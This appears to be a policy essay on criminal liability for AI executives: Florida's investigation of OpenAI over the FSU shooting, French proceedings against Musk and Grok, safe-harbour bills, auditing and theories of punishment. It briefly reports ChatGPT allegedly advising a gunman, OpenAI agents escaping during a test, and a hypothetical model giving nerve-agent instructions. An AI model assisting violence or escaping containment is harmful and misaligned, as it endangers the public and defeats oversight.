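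Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, announced an inquiry into OpenAI on 9 April 2026 and made it a criminal investigation on 21 April, after prosecutors reviewed the chat logs. In Florida, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. Uthmeier said that ChatGPT told the gunman which ammunition suited which gun, and when and where on campus he would find more people (FOX 10 Phoenix's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). He argued that ChatGPT would face a murder charge if it were a person.

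But ChatGPT is not a person, so prosecutors would have to find someone at OpenAI who meant the crime to succeed, or persuade a court to attribute both the chatbot's answers and an intention behind them to the company. Uthmeier conceded that this was "uncharted territory", according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026). He said his decision on whether to charge the company would depend on what was in its internal documents.

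The Florida Attorney General's Office says in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* that prosecutors demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026, with the date of every change. The demand covered materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on reporting crimes to the police. Prosecutors also demanded organisation charts naming executives and senior managers on three dates, the last being the day of the shooting, and a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT, with their departments and roles.

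These requests make sense if the aim is to find out who decided how ChatGPT should respond to a user planning violence. If a manager went against staff advice and weakened a rule, the documents might show it. But the list of employees also includes many people who had no part in that decision, and an engineer who learns that prosecutors have her name may become more guarded about what she writes down.

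OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman said that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources across the internet, and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity" (Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general announces criminal investigation into OpenAI over FSU shooter* (2026)). She added that, after learning of the shooting, the company had identified an account it believed to be the suspect's, given the information to the police without being asked, and was still cooperating.

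This answer addresses intent better than safety. A librarian who lends a book about shotguns has not helped anyone commit murder, but should call the police if the reader has just asked how the country would react to a shooting. Uthmeier similarly argues that the questions should at least have prompted a warning. Failing to give one might be negligent, but negligence is not enough to make someone an accomplice.

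Uthmeier's office has since widened the investigation to include the murders of two University of South Florida doctoral students, after learning that the main suspect had used ChatGPT. On 1 June it also filed a civil lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. In September Uthmeier said his office was examining how much executives knew about the chatbot's behaviour and how involved they were, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026). The criminal investigation was still open then, and prosecutors had announced no charges against OpenAI or anyone who works there.

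### Is the Florida investigation political?

Uthmeier has an obvious political interest. He is a Republican appointed by Governor Ron DeSantis, and he was running to keep the job in November 2026. He announced the investigation at a press conference and used the word "murder" before his office had seen the company's documents. His legal theory is weak, and a prosecutor who doubted he could win a conviction could still have wanted the headlines.

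However, two people died, and the chat logs are evidence. Uthmeier picked OpenAI because the accused had used its product, not because the company was unpopular. The Capitol Forum's *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable*, an opinion piece that supports him, quotes ChatGPT offering to "help recommend the right kind of firearm or ammo". It also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report about a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's systems had flagged the suspect's account, and alarmed staff had recommended intervening, but the company decided against it. Prosecutors have good reason to ask whether anything similar happened in Florida.

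Officials of both parties are also investigating OpenAI. In June 2026 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general was examining its handling of user safety, data and children (Stan, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, 2026). Alabama's Republican attorney general opened an investigation in August that names Altman personally, and Delaware's attorney general is a Democrat. This makes a partisan vendetta unlikely, but both parties could still have a political motive, because attacking an unpopular company can win votes for either.

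Uthmeier's later proposal is more concerning. In September he proposed a law under which a company could face criminal penalties if an AI system that it owns, controls or distributes takes part in a crime. The penalties could include heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of business in the state. His office did not specify what knowledge or intent prosecutors would have to prove, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). If they had to prove neither, a company whose AI assistant gave a bank robber directions to the bank might be guilty, and only the prosecutor's discretion would protect it. Legislators can still add a requirement to prove knowledge or intent. They had no draft in September, and unless the governor calls a special session, they will not consider the idea before March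 2027, CBS News reports in *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*.

Uthmeier also asked a court in September for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, *"Stop calling it safe": Florida seeks temporary injunction on OpenAI*, 2026). The same official is suing OpenAI, seeking to restrict its research and deciding whether to prosecute it. There is no evidence that he has offered to drop the criminal case in return for concessions in the civil one. But OpenAI's lawyers have to consider that possibility, and a company that thinks concessions will keep its executives out of prison may agree to terms that no court would have imposed.

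On the available evidence, the investigation is legitimate and addresses a serious question, and Uthmeier has promoted it the way a political candidate would. A murder charge against an executive who knew nothing about Ikner would be much harder to defend.

### Musk, Grok and the Paris prosecutors

French prosecutors have gone further against a named individual. They began investigating Elon Musk's social media platform X in early 2025, after members of parliament complained about its algorithms. They later widened the inquiry to include Grok, a chatbot on X made by Musk's company xAI, over posts denying the Holocaust and sexualised deepfakes of women and children. On 3 February 2026 police searched X's Paris office with help from Europol, the EU's police agency, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026).

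Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April. *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the prosecutor's office then handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies, including xAI, under formal investigation. In France, formal investigation means that a judge sees serious or consistent evidence against a suspect. It is not a conviction or a decision to hold a trial.

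In late August, Johanna Brousse, who heads the Paris prosecutors' cybercrime section, was about to publish a book calling for the judges to take that step with Musk (Noude, *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*, 2026), which suggests they had not yet done so. Her section also led the investigation of Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov. The choice of two famous foreign defendants could reflect a consistent policy towards platforms that ignore French law, or a preference for famous defendants.

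X has called the case politically motivated. The complaints did come from politicians, and Musk has openly supported far-right parties in Europe. But sexualised images of children are a matter for the police in any country, whatever the platform owner's politics. The allegation that X's algorithms favour extremists is more delicate, because it requires prosecutors to judge how a platform treats political speech. The French system has a safeguard, because judges rather than prosecutors decide whether to place Musk under formal investigation. When a prosecutor campaigns for one outcome in a bookshop, the judges' eventual decision looks less independent, even if she is right about the evidence.

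### Spain's proposal

On the day of the Paris search, Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, announced plans to make platform executives criminally liable if they fail to remove illegal or hateful content. He also wanted to make it a crime to manipulate algorithms to amplify illegal content. Both changes would need approval from parliament, where his government did not have a majority.

The plan covers people who run platforms, not people who train models, though Musk has done both at X and xAI. Overcriminalisation can begin with a vague word like "hateful". Spanish law already defines some hate crimes, but people disagree about what else is hateful. An executive who faces prison for leaving a post up but no penalty for deleting it will delete a lot of lawful speech. Musk responded to the plan by calling Sánchez a tyrant, so if Spain prosecuted him under such a law, many people would see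 it as revenge, even if the evidence was strong.

### Would the US Justice Department use the power fairly?

The economist Dean Baker wants to jail reckless AI executives. But he thinks that after a major AI incident, Attorney General Todd Blanche, formerly President Trump's personal lawyer, would most likely threaten a prosecution to get a payoff for dropping it. In a later version of his column, Baker specifies that the company would pay off Trump.

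That is a prediction, and Baker offers no AI case as evidence. But the administration's record gives the broader worry some support. In September 2025 Trump publicly urged his then Attorney General to act against several opponents, including the former FBI director James Comey and New York's attorney general, Letitia James. Prosecutors obtained indictments of both within weeks. A judge dismissed the cases in November because the prosecutor had been unlawfully appointed, and in December two grand juries refused to charge James again. Courts and jurors can stop a bad case, but only after the target has hired lawyers and spent months under suspicion.

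Political influence can also protect executives. Changpeng Zhao, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, served four months in prison for failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme, and President Trump pardoned him in October 2025. His case is one of the closest precedents for jailing a technology executive over poor safeguards.

Both kinds of influence would weaken deterrence. If a company can end a case by paying $100 million, its chief executive no longer fears prison, and the threat of prosecution works like a fine on shareholders. Executives would also learn that befriending the president protects them from prosecution better than testing their models does.

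Baker answers that state prosecutors can act when federal ones will not. A law review article, *Reconstituting Corporate Power & Accountability*, makes the related argument that states should prosecute companies and then require them to change how they do business. It explicitly rejects aiming prosecutions at any particular person. Spreading the power among 50 states does prevent one politician from protecting a favoured company everywhere, since a presidential pardon does not cover state crimes.

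But it also raises the chance of a bad prosecution. Suppose each state has a 0.2% chance per year (an invented figure) of bringing an unjustified charge against a particular executive, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the 50 states does so is then about 9.5% a year. Most state attorneys general are elected, and in Florida a criminal investigation coincided closely with a campaign. Baker's solution is therefore better at preventing favouritism than at preventing excessive prosecution.

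Pressure to prosecute also comes from the left. In an October 2026 Substack post, Sanders called for prosecuting chief executives "when their products break the law" and, in the same sentence, for a pause in advanced AI. He argued that an ordinary person who phoned in a fake homicide tip, fraudulently applied for 20 visas and hacked websites would be arrested. But that person would have done those things intentionally, while an executive may not have known about them. Linking prosecutions to a pause also invites suspicion that executives are being charged to win a policy argument.

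### The 2025 executive order

Trump signed an executive order against overcriminalisation in federal regulations on 9 May 2025. The regulations run to more than 175,000 pages, and according to the order nobody knows how many crimes they contain. Trump told agencies to publish lists of these crimes, with the state of mind each requires. He discouraged strict liability and said prosecution was most appropriate for people who know what a rule requires, choose to break it, and so cause or risk substantial public harm.

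Agencies also had to explain how they decide which cases to refer to the Justice Department. The factors include the harm or risk, the defendant's possible gain, any specialised knowledge, and whether the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. Every factor would favour referring an AI executive who knowingly skipped a compulsory test to launch a dangerous model early. The order is meant to protect people who unknowingly break obscure rules, so it is compatible with a narrow AI offence.

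It would not prevent a broad one. It covers crimes created through regulations, not those Congress defines itself, and it does not bind states. It also exempts national security, a label officials could easily apply to advanced AI. A later president can revoke it. Above all, it addresses how many crimes people might commit unwittingly and does little to stop officials from choosing whom to prosecute.

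### Safeguards on the decision to charge

A precise offence is the best protection against overcriminalisation, but it only partly protects against biased prosecution. Suppose ten companies skip a required test. A clear law makes all ten executives guilty, but a prosecutor can still choose to charge only the one who criticised the governor. If nine of the companies run the test, the prosecutor can charge only the tenth company's executive. Legislators should therefore prefer offences that few companies commit, such as lying to a regulator, to duties so demanding that every company breaches them.

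Ignoring a regulator's halt order would also be a precise offence, but a biased regulator could issue the order to a company it disfavours and then have the chief executive arrested for disobeying. Companies need a quick way to challenge such an order in court, but they should normally have to obey it in the meantime, because a dangerous system could do damage before the hearing.

Requiring prosecutors to prove knowledge or recklessness makes weak cases harder to win. In Florida, this requirement is the main obstacle to convicting anyone at OpenAI. It does less to prevent investigations into weak cases, because prosecutors can demand years of emails to find out what an executive knew.

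A technical agency could screen cases earlier. If prosecutors needed a written referral from specialists who had examined the model and the company's tests, they would find it harder to build a case on a misunderstanding or a slogan. But an agency can be too friendly to the industry it knows. South Korea long barred prosecutors from charging most competition offences unless the competition authority asked them to, and critics complained that it asked too rarely. A legislature could let an independent auditor demand a referral when the agency refuses. The agency's head would also need protection from dismissal, so that a president could not control referrals.

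Britain requires a senior official's consent for some prosecutions. Under the Bribery Act 2010, for instance, the Director of Public Prosecutions or the Director of the Serious Fraud Office must approve charges in England and Wales. This works because neither director is an elected politician. An equivalent rule in Florida would not restrain Attorney General Uthmeier, because he would be approving his own prosecutions. In the United States, consent from a panel of career prosecutors, or from a judge who had read the referral, would be more useful than consent from an attorney general.

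Published charging guidelines are inexpensive, and they are easy to revise as testing methods change. They could commit prosecutors to considering, for example, whether the executive overruled safety staff and whether the authorities had treated other companies the same way. American guidelines generally give defendants no right to have a case dismissed when prosecutors break them, so a determined prosecutor can ignore them. They are useful mainly because journalists, judges and voters can compare a charging decision with what the office promised. Prosecutors should also publish their reasons when they close a major case without charges, because favouritism towards a company is otherwise very hard to detect.

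## Can safe harbours protect careful developers without excusing careless ones?

A safe harbour is a rule that protects anyone who meets stated conditions from liability. Unlike charging guidelines, it gives a defendant who qualifies the right to have a case dismissed. Clear conditions reassure careful developers, but careless ones may find them just as easy to meet. Since 2025, American legislators have proposed several safe harbours for AI, mostly against lawsuits and civil penalties rather than prosecution.

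### Careful people under a vague rule

Calfee and Craswell analysed how people behave when they don't know exactly what a court will require, first in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985) and then in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). In the 1985 model, a defendant chooses how much risk *x* to impose on others. More risk brings a larger benefit *B(x)* but causes more expected harm *L(x)*. The court finds *x* too risky with probability *F(x)*, and a defendant who loses pays for all the harm. The defendant therefore maximises *B(x) − F(x)L(x)*.

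Uncertainty about how courts will judge care has two opposite effects. Some careless defendants escape liability, which encourages everyone to take less care. But each extra precaution also lowers the chance of being held liable, which encourages people to take more care than is worthwhile. Either effect can be larger, even if courts are as likely to be too lenient as too strict. Risk aversion pushes people further towards excessive care.

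A prison term resembles what Calfee and Craswell call a constant fine, which is the same for everyone found liable. Under such a penalty, people take too much care if a small extra precaution reduces their expected penalty more than it reduces the expected harm to others.

Suppose three months of testing is the right amount for a new model, and a fourth month would find almost nothing. The law requires "reasonable" testing. Each month of delay costs the executive $1.5 million, and the executive would pay $200 million to avoid prison. The last column adds a safe harbour that cuts the chance of conviction to 0.1% for anyone who tests for at least three months. All figures are invented.

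| Months of testing | Chance of conviction under the vague rule | Executive's expected cost | Expected cost with the safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | $13 million | $13 million |
| 3 | 2% | $8.5 million | $4.7 million |
| 4 | 1% | $8 million | $6.2 million |
| 5 | 0.7% | $8.9 million | $7.7 million |

Under the vague rule, the executive tests for four months, and customers wait a month longer for no good reason. The safe harbour cuts the expected cost of a wrongful conviction after three months of testing from $4 million to $200,000, so the executive stops testing at three months.

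If verdicts depended mostly on luck, the executive would test too little instead. Suppose the third month of testing lowered the chance of conviction only from 2.1% to 2%. It would save the executive $200,000 in expected punishment but cost $1.5 million, so the executive would stop after two months.

The model does not account for people who leave the field. An AI company can pay its executives enough to accept the risk of a wrongful conviction, but a university usually can't compensate its researchers for even a much smaller risk.

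Companies may accept quite strict conditions in return for certainty. Baker and Raskolnikov argue in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that a company facing more uncertainty gains very little by adjusting how carefully it complies, but is directly hurt by the higher chance that a regulator will disapprove. They think this helps explain why large corporations will accept less favourable rules if the rules are clear.

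### The same protection for a careless executive

Suppose an executive could gain $10 million by launching early and skipping a test that any competent developer would run. Without a safe harbour, skipping it carries a 10% chance of conviction for gross negligence, which means an expected penalty of $20 million, so the executive runs the test. But if the official checklist omits the test, completing the checklist reduces the expected penalty to $200,000, and the executive launches early. The safe harbour saves the careful executive $3.8 million and the careless one $19.8 million, so careless executives have more reason to lobby for it.

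An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect the developer of a frontier model from liability for disasters, such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. To qualify, the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and must have published a safety protocol and a transparency report, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). A developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow EU safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The official synopsis does not limit the protection to civil liability. If courts applied the protection to crimes, it would block prosecutions for gross negligence but not for recklessness.

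Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Gabriel Weil, who wants more liability for AI companies, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible", because developers would get almost complete protection from liability for extreme events in return for very little. He is right, since a company can publish a safety plan that isn't any good. The bill was still in committee in late March. In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the safe harbour, according to Miller (2026) in *It’s just a bill*.

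Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a narrower protection in the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act. It would shield developers from civil but not criminal liability for errors their products make when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses them to serve a client. To qualify, developers must publish a description of the model and the instructions that shape its behaviour, and tell professionals about its known limitations. The bill does not protect recklessness or wilful misconduct, and victims could still sue for fraud.

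In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), Lummis's office denied that the bill gives blanket immunity, because developers must disclose their specifications and professionals remain responsible for their advice. This is a fair defence for medical and legal tools, whose users can read the warnings and check the answers. Strangers hurt by an escaped AI agent can't do either, but the bill would not stop them from suing.

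The RISE Act also gives developers a reason not to look for faults, because the 30-day deadline for updating their documents starts only when they discover a serious new way the product fails. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview*, and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### Who would have to prove what

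An offence punishable by prison could include any of the protections below. To use any of them except the small-developer exemption, the accused would first have to produce some evidence. In every case, the prosecutor would have to prove what is listed in the last column beyond reasonable doubt.

| Protection | What the accused must produce | What the prosecutor must then prove |
|---|---|---|
| Due diligence | Evidence of reasonable precautions | The precautions fell far short |
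| Recognised standard | Evidence that the company followed it | The executive knew that it missed a serious danger |
| Prior approval | The regulator's decision | The executive misled the regulator or broke its conditions |
| Private certification | A valid certificate | The executive misled the certifier or knew of a serious danger it had missed |
| Expert advice | The advice, and the facts the expert received | The executive withheld facts or did not believe the advice |
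| Self-reporting (shorter sentence only) | A prompt report | The report was knowingly incomplete |
| Safety research | A research plan with containment measures | The research was a pretext or the containment was reckless |
| Small developer | Nothing | The developer was above the threshold |

A due diligence defence, like the one Slabe would give companies, doesn't rely on a list that can go out of date or an auditor that developers can influence. A jury can also accept that nobody could have foreseen the harm. But most of the expert witnesses who tell the jury what was reasonable would come from the industry, and executives would learn only at trial whether their precautions were good enough. On its own, this defence would do little to reduce the 2% chance of a wrongful conviction.

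Executives know more in advance about what the law expects when it uses a recognised standard. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* uses one. The Act has been in force since January 2026 and imposes civil penalties, not prison. Among other things, it bans developing AI intended to encourage people to commit crimes or harm themselves. It presumes that a company took reasonable care unless the state attorney general shows otherwise, and gives companies 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue.

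A Texas company also has a defence if it discovers a violation through testing, including red-teaming. The defence extends to violations found by internal review if the company substantially follows either the latest AI risk guidance from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or another recognised framework. Referring to the latest NIST guidance keeps the standard fairly current, but letting companies choose their framework helps those that prefer an easy one.

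The Texas defence rewards companies for looking for flaws in their systems, which is the right response to companies that avoid learning about risks to escape liability. But its wording does not require a company to fix what it finds. In a criminal law, the same wording could protect an executive who ran a test, discovered a dangerous flaw and launched anyway. A legislature that copied the defence should add a duty to stop or repair the system.

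In *United States v. Simon* (1969), an American appeals court upheld the convictions of accountants charged over misleading company accounts, even though eight defence experts had testified that the accounts followed accepted principles. The court reasoned that following the profession's rules was persuasive evidence of good faith but not conclusive. The same approach would be sensible for AI. An executive who followed a good standard would normally avoid conviction, but not if they knew the standard had missed something serious.

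Prior approval by a regulator gives executives the most certainty. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that, in September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. A legislature could add that an executive commits no crime by launching an approved model if they honestly told the regulator what the company knew. American courts already protect some people who reasonably relied on an official's assurance that they were acting lawfully.

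An official who examines the actual model before approving it may notice a danger that an old checklist misses. But the approval is only as reliable as the information the official has. The Federal Aviation Administration approved the Boeing 737 MAX without fully understanding its flight control software, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency. Approval can also go out of date within days. Dean Ball notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers update their models almost weekly. A regulator would therefore have to approve the company's procedures for making changes as well as the model itself.

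Expert advice is useful for new dangers that no standard covers yet, but an executive can look for an expert who will give a convenient opinion. In American law, a lawyer's advice can help show that a defendant did not break the law wilfully, if the defendant gave the lawyer all the important facts. An AI law could protect executives who rely on outside experts only if they show those experts any objections from the company's own safety staff, such as a worried engineer's memo.

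### Private certifiers and who pays them

California considered a much stronger protection before it passed SB 813. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the original bill, under which the state attorney general would authorise private organisations to certify AI products. Certification would have given both the developer and companies using the product a complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The victim's family could not have sued that company or the software's developer.

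The committee expected developers to do the minimum needed for a certificate, and certifiers to compete for customers by lowering their standards. It also pointed out that companies using a certified product would have a reason not to examine its dangers, since ignorance would help show they had intended no harm. No certifier could anticipate every risk of a complex system. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier, and Ball, who made a similar proposal in his paper, was a fellow at Fathom. Legislators had good reason to check who would profit from the idea, though that does not make it wrong.

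Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, first agreed to replace the complete defence with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the victim could rebut. Legislators later removed the presumption too, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. Governor Newsom signed the final bill on 9 September 2026. In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, McNerney describes a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. The state has until the start of 2028 to set the criteria for recognising auditors.

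SB 813 contains no safe harbour. If someone claims that an AI system caused harm, an audit of the system under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). This resembles the rule in *Simon*, but the provision seems to be about lawsuits and creates no defence to a criminal charge.

The law lets companies pay their auditors market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the audit's result. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence. These rules prevent the most blatant conflict of interest. But every auditor knows that a company that dislikes an honest report can still hire someone else next year.

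Changing who chooses and pays the auditor can make audits more accurate. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in an experiment on factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. When factories chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others check their work. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. AI safety is harder to measure than factory emissions, but regulators could assign and pay AI auditors in the same way.

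Ball proposes a different way to deter lenient certifiers. A government commission would license several private certifiers, each of which would audit its developers every year. If a certifier ignored violations, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose protection from lawsuits over users' misuse. Developers would therefore avoid a certifier known to be lax. Ball also suggests limiting how many of a certifier's staff can come from the industry. His proposal covers only civil liability, and no legislature has adopted it in full.

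The threat is clever, but it would punish careful developers for a rival's misconduct, which brings back the uncertainty a safe harbour is meant to remove. The commission might also hesitate to remove protection from half the industry at once. In a criminal law, it would be fairer to let developers keep their protection for a few months while they find another certifier, unless they knew the old one was ignoring violations.

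Another part of Ball's plan would not work for a crime of gross negligence. His protection ends if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, which makes sense in a lawsuit where ordinary negligence would otherwise be enough to win. But if the crime itself requires gross negligence, anyone who could be convicted would already have lost the protection. A criminal safe harbour needs conditions that an executive can check before launch, such as whether the required tests are complete.

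### Reports, research and small developers

A law could offer shorter sentences to executives who report problems promptly, without relying on a technical standard or paid auditor. Their reports could also reveal dangers that nobody had foreseen. The Environmental Protection Agency's leniency programme generally requires companies to report violations within 21 days of discovering them and to correct them within 60. An escaped AI agent can do damage in minutes, so an AI law would need a deadline of hours or days.

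Safety researchers need stronger protection because they sometimes have to create the danger they study. A university group might train a small model to deceive its users in order to learn how to detect deception. If building systems with dangerous abilities were a crime, the group would be guilty unless the law made an exception. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. The policy protects researchers who try to avoid harming the public and use what they learn mainly to improve security. It would not cover a new AI offence, and it binds only federal prosecutors, so researchers would need an exception in the statute.

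A badly drafted exemption would be worse than none. OpenAI's agents escaped in July during a test, so an exemption for all testing could have protected the people responsible. The Texas law comes close to this, since the attorney general cannot seek penalties over a system that nobody has deployed. It also creates a programme that lets companies test AI for a limited time under lighter rules, although the law's core prohibitions still apply, according to Tech Policy Press' *Texas just created a new model for state AI regulation*. A criminal law should exempt creating and studying a dangerous ability, but not recklessly letting it out. To stop companies from relabelling product development as research, the law could require them to share their safety findings with the regulator.

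A threshold based on size protects small developers whether or not they are careful. It spares volunteers the cost of a lawyer, but it does nothing to encourage safety among developers below the threshold. It can also miss new kinds of dangerous model. Ball points out that many thresholds would not have covered "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from extra training after the main training run. He would regulate whole companies instead, including the models they use only internally. This would be harder to avoid than a threshold for each model, but it could miss a new company with one dangerous product.

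### When nobody foresaw the harm

Suppose a company meets a good standard, an honest auditor approves its work, and the model then causes a kind of disaster no expert had predicted. Imprisoning the executive would be unjust and would deter little, because people can't take precautions against a danger they can't anticipate. But the victims would still need compensation, and the company should have a reason to search for dangers that the standard misses.

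A legislature can satisfy both concerns by protecting the executive from prison while leaving the company liable for damages. In the United States, the RISE Act and the early versions of SB 813 would have done the opposite, stopping some victims from recovering money but giving executives no protection from prosecution. A criminal safe harbour can be more generous than a civil one because it doesn't make victims pay for the accident.

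Some members of Congress want more liability, including the senators behind the bill on hacking by AI agents. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Congress could make lawsuits easier and still protect careful executives from prison.

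### When protection should end

An executive who lies to a regulator, certifier or expert should lose any protection based on that person's decision or advice. Because causes are so hard to trace in AI, this should apply even if the prosecutor can't prove that the lie led to the disaster. The RISE Act is more lenient, since a developer who fails to update its documents in time loses immunity only for harm caused by that failure.

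An executive who falsified results, or learned of a serious danger and kept quiet, should lose the protection of having followed a recognised standard. A researcher who hides an escape should lose the research exception, and an executive who knowingly leaves important facts out of a report should get no reduction in sentence. A due diligence defence needs no special rule for concealment, because the jury can weigh it with everything else. Small developers should keep their exemption unless they lied about their size, though lying to a regulator can still be a separate crime.

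Only people who took part in the deception, or who knew about it and relied on the safe harbour anyway, should lose its protection. An engineer should not be criminally liable because her manager altered a report without telling her. The prosecutor should also have to prove that the false statement was deliberate and concerned something important. Every long safety file contains mistakes, and if there were a 1% chance that a jury would mistake one for a lie and convict, the careful executive's expected cost would rise from $200,000 to more than $2 million. Developers should therefore be able to correct honest errors without losing their protection.

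## Is punishment justified even if it deters nobody?

Many people who want reckless AI executives imprisoned would still want this even if the threat of prison deterred nobody. Some think the executives deserve to suffer for what they did. Others think the state should publicly condemn the conduct, which a fine may fail to do.

Suppose two companies release similar models, and poisoners use each model to kill 50 people. At one company, the safety team had warned the chief executive in writing that the model gave working instructions for a nerve agent, and had asked for two months to fix it. The chief executive read the warning but released the model anyway to beat a rival. At the other company, the chief executive delayed the release for three months while staff and outside experts looked for this danger, but they did not find it.

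### What the reckless executive deserves

Retributivists believe that the state should punish wrongdoers because they deserve it, in proportion to their guilt. The reckless executive knowingly put strangers in danger for profit, without asking them. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, describe a murderer who committed the crime decades ago and is now too infirm to kill again, and whose punishment nobody else will ever learn of. There is no practical reason to punish the murderer, but a retributivist can still see a reason to do so. The same would be true of the reckless executive if they had retired and nobody could ever build such a model again.

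Desert also limits punishment. Abbott and Sarch give the example of executing a jaywalker, which would be wrong even if it saved lives by frightening other pedestrians. One defence of this limit, which goes back to Kant, is that the state may not use a person merely as a tool for other people's benefit. On this view, the state could not jail the careful executive, even if doing so made every AI company double its testing.

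Proportion also matters for the Sanders–Casar bill, which would allow up to 20 years in prison for violating its pause on advanced AI. A researcher who secretly trained a harmless model during the pause would deserve far less than that, so a retributivist judge would have to impose a much shorter sentence.

Critics of retribution object that it adds the offender's suffering to everyone else's and repairs nothing. Abbott and Sarch take retribution seriously but assume that most of the case for punishment comes from preventing harm. That seems right for new AI offences. Creating one risks convicting people wrongly and leading developers to hide test results, and it would be reckless to accept those risks for a benefit that many philosophers doubt exists. Retribution is more persuasive when a suitable crime already exists, as a reason not to let a rich offender pay to avoid punishment.

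### Condemnation or a price

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1965 that punishment expresses condemnation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment*, he thought condemnation distinguished punishment from "nonpunitive penalties" such as parking tickets and demotions.

People can treat a fine as a price. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied day-care centres in Haifa that began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they felt they were paying for the extra time. An AI company might similarly treat a $5 million fine for skipping a test as a cost of launching. Slabe makes the related point that civil damages move money from one party to another without marking the conduct as wrong.

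The legal scholar Dan Kahan argued in 1996 that Americans resist replacing prison with fines and community service because these condemn the offender too weakly. *Alternative punishments*, a study comparing sentences chosen by the public with those chosen by federal judges, gives some reason to doubt this. The public imposed far larger fines and more community service than the judges did, and matched both more closely to the seriousness of the crime. Ordinary people may therefore accept a large enough personal fine as real condemnation, though a billionaire's fine would have to be very large.

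Feinberg thought that punishing the guilty also helps to absolve those who were not involved. After the nerve agent attack, the public might blame everyone who worked on the model, but a trial could establish that the safety team had tried to stop the release.

This argument supports convicting the reckless executive more strongly than it supports a long sentence. If condemnation is the aim, a public verdict with a short sentence might achieve most of it. The executive may still insist after the verdict that the release was right. That would frustrate anyone who hoped punishment would lead to repentance, but the court would still have told the victims' families that the state took their side.

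Convicting a careful executive would condemn someone who had done nothing wrong. Pomona College's *The Expressive Theory* reports that Feinberg used this idea to explain why people tolerate strict liability when the penalty is a fine but not when it is prison. The philosopher Antony Duff, quoted by Abbott and Sarch, goes further and calls a legal system that criminalises conduct nobody even alleges to be wrongful "a perversion of criminal law".

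It is debatable whether expressing condemnation is a separate justification for punishment. If condemnation is valuable because it changes how other executives behave, the argument depends on prevention, and if it is valuable because the offender has earned it, the argument is a form of retribution. Someone who rejects both arguments can still say that a state owes victims an official acknowledgement that they were wronged. That is a real benefit, but a public inquiry might provide some of it without sending anyone to prison.

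### Anger without a culprit

Relatives of the people killed with the careful executive's model would probably be just as angry as the other victims' relatives. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher predicted that autonomous machines would often create a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it. People who suffer harm look for someone who deserves punishment. Machines will cause more of the harm as they do more of the work, but a machine lacks the mental capacities that guilt requires, and its makers may not have intended or foreseen what it did.

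He cites experiments in which people claimed to favour deterrence but chose punishments based on how blameworthy the offender was. He also notes that after the 2008 financial crisis, many people were not satisfied with fines on banks and wanted individual bankers punished.

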